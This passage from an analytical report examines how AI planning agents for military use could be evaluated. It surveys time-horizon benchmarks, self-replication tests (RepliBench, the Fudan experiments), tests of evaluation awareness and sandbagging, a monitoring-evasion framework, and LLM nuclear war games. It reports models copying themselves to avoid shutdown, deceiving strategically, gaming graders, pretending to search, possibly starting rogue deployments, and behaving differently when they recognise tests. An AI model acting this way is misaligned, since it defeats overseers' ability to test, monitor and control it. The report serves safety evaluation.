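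The companies' frameworks have no formal military exclusion. Google would presumably treat supplying a model to a defence ministry as an external release, and so check the model's stealth and situational awareness first. Anthropic's misalignment threshold fits the agent best, because officers rely on the agent and it has access to sensitive assets and can act towards a goal. The agent could plausibly raise the odds of a *global* catastrophe if it works on nuclear targets, but probably not if it picks bridges for a single division to attack.

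Even then, Anthropic commits for that threshold to describing the model, its monitoring and the level of risk in its risk reports. Those reports have to cover publicly deployed models and some that the company uses internally, so they might not have to cover a model supplied only to a government. The company may also redact material from the public version to comply with national security restrictions.

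A developer could add its own limits by contract, such as a duty to keep the agent's off switch working, though the Pentagon's demand that suppliers accept "any lawful use" makes this harder. All of these rules regulate companies, so if an army trains its own model, keeps it on its own computers and uses it to plan attacks, none of them requires anyone to check whether the model can copy itself or recognize a test.

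## Tests of planning and self-replication

Evaluators already have tests for planning and self-replication, although they didn't design either with weapons in mind. Their best-known measure of planning is an indirect one, the length of the tasks an AI agent can finish, since long tasks usually require an agent to plan, keep track of its progress and recover from mistakes. They test self-replication more directly, by asking an agent to carry out each step of copying itself and seeing which ones it can complete.

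### Measuring agents in human hours

METR, the nonprofit that questioned Anthropic's assessment of automated research, publishes the most widely cited time horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. Skilled people do the tasks against the clock. The original set had 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes three seconds. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours.
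2. AI agents attempt the same tasks, usually eight times each. A program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. Researchers fit a logistic curve to each agent's results. This S-shaped curve relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty.
4. They read the horizon off the curve. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that it will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it will succeed four times in five.

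The curve has this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate:

horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, from May 2026, provides numbers for an example. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, it put the best public models of early 2026 at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%. A *β* of 2/3 fits both figures, because 12 × (1/4)^(3/2) = 12 × 1/8 = 1.5. The same curve then predicts success on other tasks:

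| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 96% |
| 1.5 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 68% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 35% |

A commander would probably want attack-planning software to succeed more than 80% of the time. On this curve, the 99% horizon is only 44 seconds. That figure is unreliable, because METR has too few tasks to measure a 99% horizon and the curve fits very short tasks badly. But the horizon clearly shrinks fast as the required reliability rises.

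A 12-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents typically finish several times faster. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. By this measure, a drone that circles for a day looking for tanks hasn't completed a day-long task, and software that checks 10,000 satellite images for rocket launchers may need a horizon of only a minute or so. An agent that runs a campaign, where each day's results change the next day's plan, would need a much longer horizon.

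The 50% in a 50% horizon is also an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of success on a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with the last group.

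### The figures for 2026

Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, a model from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. Over that period the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks and increased the number of long ones from 14 to 31. Measured on the larger set, horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, a little over four months.

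The models soon exceeded what the larger set could reliably measure, too. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. According to Metavert, the May risk report estimated that AI companies' unreleased models were probably at 16 hours or more for 50% success, and three to four hours for 80%.

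In November, METR published new results from longer, more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that growth is still exponential for some abilities, but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were at least "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

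The newest public models fit the same pattern. METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Planning a battle is closer to AI research than to those tasks, because no program can grade the plan and its success depends partly on what the enemy does.

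### How precise is a horizon?

The growth rate of time horizons is much better established than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value of a 12-hour horizon could be anything from 5 to 28 hours.

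METR (2026) ran its own checks in March, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6. When it excluded publicly available tasks, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven. METR attributed the drop mainly to the model's strong results on a handful of research tasks, and those results seemed legitimate.

In another check, METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, including those it had failed. This lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine but almost doubled its 80% horizon. In the real data, the model occasionally fails very easy tasks, and fitting those failures flattens the curve, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks. So a model can get a longer 50% horizon by doing worse on easy tasks. METR still thinks that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve, and that it often changes the horizon by a factor of two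 in either direction.

A more basic problem is that the time a task takes people may be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. For 29% of the tasks, the human time came from an expert rather than from people who had successfully done the task. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

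*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler explanation for why agents fail at long tasks: they are equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task. Their success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of nearly four. The measured 80% horizon was only 1.5 hours, so a constant chance of failure cannot fully explain the results. Some short tasks may simply be hard for AI.

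The causes of failure also show that the horizon measures more than planning. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by a later model, o1. GPT-4 most often failed by repeating an action that hadn't worked, which accounted for 12 of its failures but only two of o1's. The later model more often gave up too early. Poor planning or choice of tools explained only four of GPT-4's failures and six of o1's. Much of the early growth in horizons seems to have come from agents noticing their mistakes, which planners need to do but isn't the same as making a good plan.

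According to Metavert, the May risk report found that at least 16% of the runs marked as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. An agent that tricks the marking program has shown some ability, but not the one METR set out to measure.

### Real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, in that they come with clear instructions and need no background knowledge of a particular company. Kwa and colleagues scored some of them on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both.

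People also work much faster when they have background knowledge. On problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor 12 hours might take a maintainer between about 40 minutes and two and a half hours. An experienced staff officer is more like the maintainer, so a 12-hour horizon may correspond to staff work that takes the officer much less than 12 hours.

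Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the real horizons are far shorter. He used data from OpenAI and Google on the work that people inside those companies give to AI. At 80% success, forecasts for the same models were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. For the best models on 1 September, the forecast was 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI's figure must be about 12 minutes.

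This comparison makes METR look worse than it should, because the 26.7 hours is extrapolated from a different index of AI ability. METR's own 80% figure for public models in early 2026 was 1.5 hours. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Still, 12 minutes is far below 1.5 hours, and the 12-minute figure is for newer models.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a more direct test, because it gave AI agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. People then judged whether each result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. That result is more than a year old, so it is a poor guide to current models.

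More recent evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organization. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. This work is also easier than military planning in an important respect, because no opponent is trying to disrupt it.

Paragraph 25 doesn't track any of this progress. A drone that finds tanks on its own gets the same classification whether its planner has a horizon of two minutes or two weeks. The classification is also the same whether the planner is reliable or fails one task in five, although an unreliable planner may make the drone more likely to hit the wrong target. A longer horizon affects the classification only if it enables a system to choose its own targets, and METR's tests don't measure whether it does.

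### RepliBench

An agent that wants to survive outside its owner's control has to do more than copy a file. The AI Security Institute, a British government body also known as UK AISI, therefore broke self-replication down into parts when it built its RepliBench tests in 2025. The agent has to:

- get hold of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- obtain resources, such as money and computing power
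- set up a working copy on another computer
- keep the copy running for a long time

The institute tested five leading models on these abilities, using 86 tasks grouped into 20 families. *RepliBench* concludes that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time, but that they succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly. They could rent cloud computers and copy model weights out of systems with simple security. They had more trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running.

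The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when the institute used only the hardest versions. The scoring was generous because a model passed a task if any of ten attempts succeeded. An agent with a 7% chance on each attempt would pass slightly more than half the time, since 1 − 0.93^10 is about 0.52. This scoring makes sense if an agent can keep trying without anyone noticing, but inside a company with a competent security team, nine failed attempts might well expose it.

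Testing the four abilities separately also doesn't show how often an agent could do all four together. If an agent had a 50% chance of succeeding at each, and these chances were independent, it would manage all four only about 6% of the time. The real odds could be higher or lower. They could be higher because an agent that is good at one part is probably good at others, and because it may be able to skip a part if someone has already given it a cloud account.

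Self-replication abilities increased quickly in later models, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The article describes UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers the institute's first two years of testing. Two of the most advanced models succeeded in more than 60% of the institute's self-replication tests, though the institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

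### The Fudan experiments

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already made a much stronger claim in December 2024. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reported that two AI systems had created live, separate copies of themselves, one in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. The systems ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which were weaker than the leading models at the time. The paper also reported that they could copy themselves to avoid shutdown and could produce chains of copies, and it warned of "an uncontrolled population of AIs".

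A second Fudan paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate themselves and that this ability increased with the models' general capability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models and concluded that the risk was minimal. The Fudan team said it had followed the same evaluation protocol.

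The two sides probably disagree about how much a system must do to count as self-replicating, since it would be odd if weaker models could do what stronger ones couldn't. Meta and Alibaba let anyone download these models, so an agent running on one doesn't have to steal its weights from a guarded server. It also doesn't have to earn money or rent a computer if the researchers provide the machine. Its remaining task is mostly the third item on the RepliBench list. UK AISI similarly said that earlier tests covered only some aspects of replication, such as copying weights between machines.

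Another objection is that the researchers told the systems to copy themselves and gave them software tools to do it. "No human intervention" in the second paper's title means that nobody helped during the attempt.

These objections defeat the claim that the systems had crossed a red line, but the experiments still indicate that modest, freely available models could carry out the mechanical part of self-replication by the end of 2024. The easy conditions at Fudan may even be realistic for an army. A drone with a model on board carries the model's weights, and an army that runs a model on its own computers has already supplied the hardware. An agent in either position could skip the steps that were hardest for the models in RepliBench, at least until it tried to leave the army's network.

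### Agents that are already inside

In 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report, along with private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes the conclusion that agents working inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs on its own without people knowing.

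This finding is more worrying than a high score on RepliBench because it concerns agents with access to real computers and considers motive as well as ability. But it is weaker evidence in one way, because it is an overall judgment about what could plausibly happen, not a count of successful attempts. Starting a minimal rogue deployment is also easier than keeping it going once someone is looking for it.

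RepliBench and the Fudan experiments cannot settle what an agent would do outside the laboratory. Evaluators choose the goal in these tests, so a pass shows that a model can copy itself when asked but reveals little about whether it would do so unasked. Evaluators also prepare the computers, and an agent that does well on an undefended test machine might quickly fail against a real security team, which could cut off the network, cancel the agent's passwords and track down its copies.

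A failed test is also ambiguous, because a capable model can fail when it has the wrong tools or supporting software. METR therefore tries different set-ups on a smaller group of tasks before it measures a model's time horizon. Self-replication tests presumably have the same problem, so an agent that fails in one set-up might succeed after its users improve its tools.

Paragraph 25 covers neither self-replication nor planning. A model that went from failing all 86 RepliBench tasks to passing all of them would keep the same legal status. That status might change if a copy of the model reached a computer that controls a weapon, but RepliBench doesn't test for that.

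## Tests of situational awareness

Scores on planning and self-replication tests are a good guide to real use only if a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. A model that can tell a test from real use might behave differently, so evaluators also measure situational awareness in the AI safety sense.

### From quiz questions to challenges

Laine and colleagues published an early question set, the Situational Awareness Dataset, in 2024. The survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) says it has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes one category in which the model reads a short excerpt and decides whether it comes from a test or from real use. These questions can measure what a model knows about its circumstances, but they reveal less about whether it could use that knowledge during a long task.

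Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes two kinds of challenge in which a model benefits from knowing about its own situation. In the situational awareness challenges, an agent has to notice something about its set-up and act on it. For example, its task requires writing more text at a time than a setting allows, so it succeeds only if it finds and changes the setting. In the stealth challenges, the agent has to reach an objective without raising suspicion while another system makes occasional checks.

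Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the 11 situational awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges. Google had argued that to cause severe harm through sabotage, a model needs only basic situational awareness but must be as stealthy as the best humans. It concluded that Gemini 3 Pro fell short on both. Outside evaluators found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances, but Google answered that the model wasn't capable enough for this to cause severe harm. That argument holds only while the scores stay low, and these scores are a year old.

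In some transcripts, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that its environment looked artificial. A model that recognizes a test might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, so the scores may understate its abilities. Google looked for sandbagging and found no examples, but a model that held back without writing anything about it would be hard to catch this way.

### Telling a test from real use

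Li and colleagues built a benchmark that measures only whether a model can recognize a test. They collected 746 transcripts of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model reads a transcript and answers up to five closed questions about it, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would have harmed anyone in the real world. The transcript's score is the share of answers that indicate a test.

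They then calculate AUROC, which is how often a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. A model that guesses would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest among that company's models.

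Small differences between models' scores mean little here. Using a fixed set of questions instead of choosing the best ones for each model lowers a score by up to 0.08, and the best and worst models differ by only 0.13. Which model wrote the transcripts of real use also matters, because every model rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's tests with actual ChatGPT conversations. They had GPT-5.2 generate responses in both settings, then asked separate copies of the model which setting each transcript came from. In every group of standard tests, the copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests, compared with only 5.38% of the real conversations. The clues were mostly mundane, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called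 solution.py.

At these rates, a model that misbehaved only when the detector answered "real" could do so in about 95% of real conversations and at most 1.1% of tests.

But the copies were answering a direct question about a finished transcript. As *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, asking afterwards doesn't reveal whether the model recognized the test while it was working. When nobody asked, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the group of alignment tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. In the other runs, the model may not have considered whether it was being tested, or it may have recognized the test without writing that down. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares such remarks in safety tests and real traffic, warns that their absence isn't evidence that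 a model is unaware.

Researchers can study whether a model recognizes a test without saying so by training it to give a harmless sign during tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to add type hints, which are optional labels in computer code, during evaluations but not in real use. If the model adds type hints without mentioning a test, it has probably recognized one silently. An evaluator can't use this method on a model that nobody has trained to give the sign.

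Recognizing an evaluation may also involve more than one ability. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found at least three weakly linked traits in open models, and only one of the 15 correlations between its measures was statistically significant. So a low score on one test of awareness is weak evidence of how a model would score on another.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

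The best evidence that a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior comes from experiments that interfere with the model's internal activity. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to say that it was being tested. In some cases the model then became more likely to take misaligned actions in scenarios designed to tempt it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, though interfering with a model may have side effects. In similar experiments on other models, the effects varied in size and direction.

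Other results suggest that the problem is less common. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a gap of more than 1% in compliance with requests between when they seemed to be observed and when they didn't. It cites another study in which stated awareness had little effect on behaviour. Recognising a test seems to affect some models a lot and many others hardly at all, and an evaluator doesn't know in advance which kind a new model is.

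In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned because the model so often said that it was being tested, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). The evaluator could withhold judgment without showing that the model was behaving better than usual, because nobody could rule that out.

Developers now often discuss test awareness in system cards, the documents they publish with new models, but the figures need careful interpretation. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more remarks about testing than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this mainly to more frequent and differently worded refusals, so the model may not be much more aware of testing. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic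 raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### How wrong a failure rate can be

Suppose a system fails on 5% of real missions. It recognizes 80% of its tests, and fails only 0.5% of the time in those. In the tests it doesn't recognize, it behaves as it would in the field. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tests should then expect:

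- 4 failures in the 800 tests that the system recognizes
- 10 failures in the 200 that it doesn't

The evaluator reports a failure rate of 1.4%, but 1,000 real missions would produce about 50 failures. In general:

m = r × b + (1 − r) × f

Here *m* is the measured failure rate, *r* is the share of tests that the system recognizes, *b* is its failure rate in those tests, and *f* is its failure rate in real use. Changing only *r* gives:

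| Share of tests recognized | Measured failure rate | Real rate divided by measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 1 |
| 50% | 2.75% | 1.8 |
| 80% | 1.4% | 3.6 |
| 99% | 0.55% | 9.2 |

Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help. With 10,000 tests, the evaluator would get about 140 failures and be more confident in the same wrong estimate.

An evaluator who knew *r* and *b* could work backwards to the real rate, but when the system recognizes nearly every test, a small error in the recognition rate greatly changes the result. In the last row, an evaluator who thought the system recognized 98% of tests instead of 99% would calculate a real rate of 2.75%, about half the true figure. The detector in OpenAI's experiment was at 98.9% or above on every group of standard tests.

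The values of *b* and *f* in this example are invented, and they would be equal for a model that doesn't act on what it recognizes. The error can also go the other way, because a model may behave worse in a test if it concludes that nothing real is at stake. That conclusion can be dangerous because tests sometimes affect the real world, as in the UK AISI incident of July 2026, described in a later section.

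### Weapons tests and legal review

Weapons testing and legal review both depend on the assumption that behaviour under test predicts behaviour in use. A reviewer deciding whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians will normally rely on trials. The testing rules in Directive 3000.09 depend on the same assumption, as does the Geneva text's requirement that users can anticipate a weapon's effects.

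It is reasonable to assume that most weapons won't behave differently because they recognize a test. The Phalanx gun can't recognize one, and neither can a drone whose software only compares camera images with pictures of tanks. Such a drone may still do worse in combat than in trials because of fog, decoys or unfamiliar vehicles, but more varied trials would reveal much of that. A simple machine can also behave differently under test if its makers program it to, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that ran cleaner during emissions tests. That deception is the manufacturer's, and inspectors can look for it in the code.

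This concern applies to weapons in which a general-purpose model does the planning or chooses the targets, such as a drone with a language model on board or an agent at headquarters that sends orders straight to missiles. If the model only plans the route and simpler software identifies the tanks, only the test results for route planning are in doubt. Test results are also in doubt for an agent that only advises officers, but such an agent may never go through a weapons review.

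None of the studies above tested a weapon, so we don't know how well a model would recognize a military trial. But the clues might be at least as obvious as a file called solution.py. For example, a drone could have the coordinates of a well-known test range, or an agent could get orders about an invented country with no news coverage.

Li and colleagues recommend publishing recognition scores alongside safety results, and a legal reviewer could ask for the same. A score near 0.5 would be somewhat reassuring if the model answered the questions honestly. If the score were high, the reviewer would need other evidence for the weapon's failure rate, although a high score wouldn't show that the weapon misbehaves.

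Williams and colleagues offer a way to make tests harder for models to recognize. They take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off before a reply, and have the new model write that reply. Tests built this way came within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic on all three of their measures of test awareness. When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search.

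An army could replay recorded missions in the same way, but it would have much less data than OpenAI, which analysed about 1.3 million conversations. The first weapon of its kind would have no missions to replay. The method also tests one reply at a time, while a battle soon departs from the recording because the enemy reacts to what the new model does. Even a sample as large as OpenAI's would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

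The remaining option is to look inside the model, as in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment. This requires access to the model's weights, so an army that rents a closed model would need the supplier's help.

### Thirteen warning signs

Even clear evidence that a weapon's model recognizes tests wouldn't mean that it was about to escape anyone's control. Huang and colleagues make this argument for warning signs in general, which is why their framework combines three factors. They divide the factors into 13 aspects, which they measure with 29 tasks:

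- Misaligned motive covers curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, and sycophancy, which means seeking people's approval at the expense of truth or safety.
- Harm-enabling capability covers autonomy (including self-replication), hacking, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Monitoring evasion covers situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion and sabotage of the monitoring itself.

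In one of the two awareness tasks, a model must identify which stage of development it is in, such as training, testing or deployment. In the other, it must determine whether any of the files around it contains a program that monitors it. The models averaged 0.71 out of 1 on awareness, but only 0.18 on sandbagging and 0.21 on sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the more aware models but was much less willing than Gemini 3 Pro to act on what it recognized. A test of awareness alone would therefore have been a poor way to tell which of the two needed closer monitoring.

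The overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. Each overall score is the product of three factors, but each factor is a plain average, so being good at persuasion can make up for having no situational awareness. Suppose a model scores 0.4 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.4 for evasion, for an overall score of 0.096. If its situational awareness doubles from 0.5 to 1, its evasion score rises only to 0.5 and its overall score to 0.12. That may be too small a change if a model that reliably recognizes tests can distort its results on all the other tasks.

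The framework's correlation of 0.84 with failures in simulations is based on each model's average. When the team compared models on individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation. A high correlation also doesn't show that multiplying the factors works better than adding them, because both methods would probably rank these 13 models in a similar order.

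The framework is still useful for deciding what to fix. Retraining one model, Qwen3.5-27B, only on the motives where it had scored badly cut its failure rate in the simulations from 32% to 25%, with little loss of general ability. Warning the monitor about the model's habits of deception and persuasion, without any retraining, reduced the rate only to 30%. The two measures together reduced it to 22%, still more than two-thirds of the original rate.

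A weapon would need a different version of the capability factor. Huang and colleagues measure whether a model could do harm through its own skills, such as hacking. A model connected to a missile battery doesn't need those skills, because the army has already given it the means to kill. Such a model could score low overall and still be more dangerous than a highly capable model with no weapon.

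## AI planning in military command: simulations and reported use

In the military uses of AI planning reported so far, the model advises officers and doesn't fire weapons. As a decision-support system, it falls outside paragraph 25, like the agent at headquarters. Its advice can still largely determine which targets an army hits.

### Advising on a strike and carrying it out

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, divides targeting into four phases: setting goals, drawing up target lists, carrying out the mission and assessing the damage. An autonomous weapon works only in the mission phase, where it carries out a decision that people made in general terms beforehand. A decision-support system can help in every phase, although its use for setting goals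 is probably still mostly aspirational.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a farmer for a fighter will attack him unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system kills him only if a person believes it and acts on it. Time limits and off switches therefore help with weapons, but with decision support it matters more whether officers can question, correct or ignore the software's output.

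The same rules of international humanitarian law govern attacks that use autonomous weapons and attacks planned with decision-support software. The main legal worry about an autonomous weapon is whether a judgment made before launch still holds when the weapon strikes, while for decision support it is how far an officer may rely on the software when making the judgment. It is also unclear whether decision-support software needs a legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC thinks the requirement covers software that is built into weapons or influences how armies use them. On that view, an AI planning agent at headquarters would need a review.

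The line between decision support and autonomous weapons can move in practice. The American Patriot missile system, like the Phalanx gun, can fire with or without an operator's approval. Blanchard and Bruun also describe decision support that becomes a "de facto" autonomous weapon because its operators passively approve whatever it recommends. Only the operators' habits have to change, so inspecting the software and the missiles would not reveal the shift.

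### War games with language models

The best-known early experiment is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). It had five models, which companies have long since replaced, play a game with eight invented nations over 14 simulated days. In each game, one model played all eight nations. Every day, each nation picked from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Each model played ten games from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

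"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" scored each action by severity: −2 for de-escalation, 4 for posturing, 28 for non-nuclear violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. Every model escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly during the game. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in 0.13% to 0.21% of their actions, depending on the starting scenario. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, used them in about 7% of its actions, which suggests that safety training makes a large difference.

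A model's instructions also affect how much it escalates. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the neutral game with one small model. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, and making its output less random cut the score by up to 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature. Results from one small model are weak support for that conclusion. The game also didn't measure whether nations achieved their aims, so a nation that gave in to every demand would have scored very well.

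In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at once. Over 21 games and 329 turns, the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games and threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 76%.

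| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 7% is a single case. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. The last column also counts two all-out wars for GPT-5.2, but both came from a rule that simulates accidents by occasionally replacing a model's action with a more extreme one.

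GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference. Still, an evaluator who had run only the games without deadlines would have called the model restrained.

The rules of the game probably explain some of the violence. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. The briefing for one of the two leaders also described him as unpredictable and willing to take risks. Payne's results show that these models will use nuclear weapons in a game that rewards escalation. They are much weaker evidence of what the models would advise a real president to do.

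Later work found much less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions based on 151 scenarios, five times each, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but chose to threaten their use in 8% to 22%.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. Payne's percentages are per game and these are per answer, but that doesn't fully explain the gap. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 27% of games, well below GPT-5.2's 64%. Differences in the scoring, the opponent and the history of the crisis presumably account for much of the rest.

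Inconsistency may be the more practical problem for a general. Only 43% of the crisis questions got the same answer in all five runs. On 24% of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

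### What a war game can't show

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same games or answer the same questions, so it is hard to say whether the models were unusually aggressive. Payne cites a 2024 study in which models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the US and China, but that study tested much older models.

A model may also treat a war game as fiction. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions had real consequences, but they also named the nations after colours, which strongly suggests that the nations are fictional. A model could therefore be more or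 less cautious in a real crisis than in a game.

Framing affects the results even within a game. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland, and all eight models escalated more after the researchers primed them with coercion. The study counted economic pressure and harsh rhetoric as escalation, so this result is weak evidence about the use of force.

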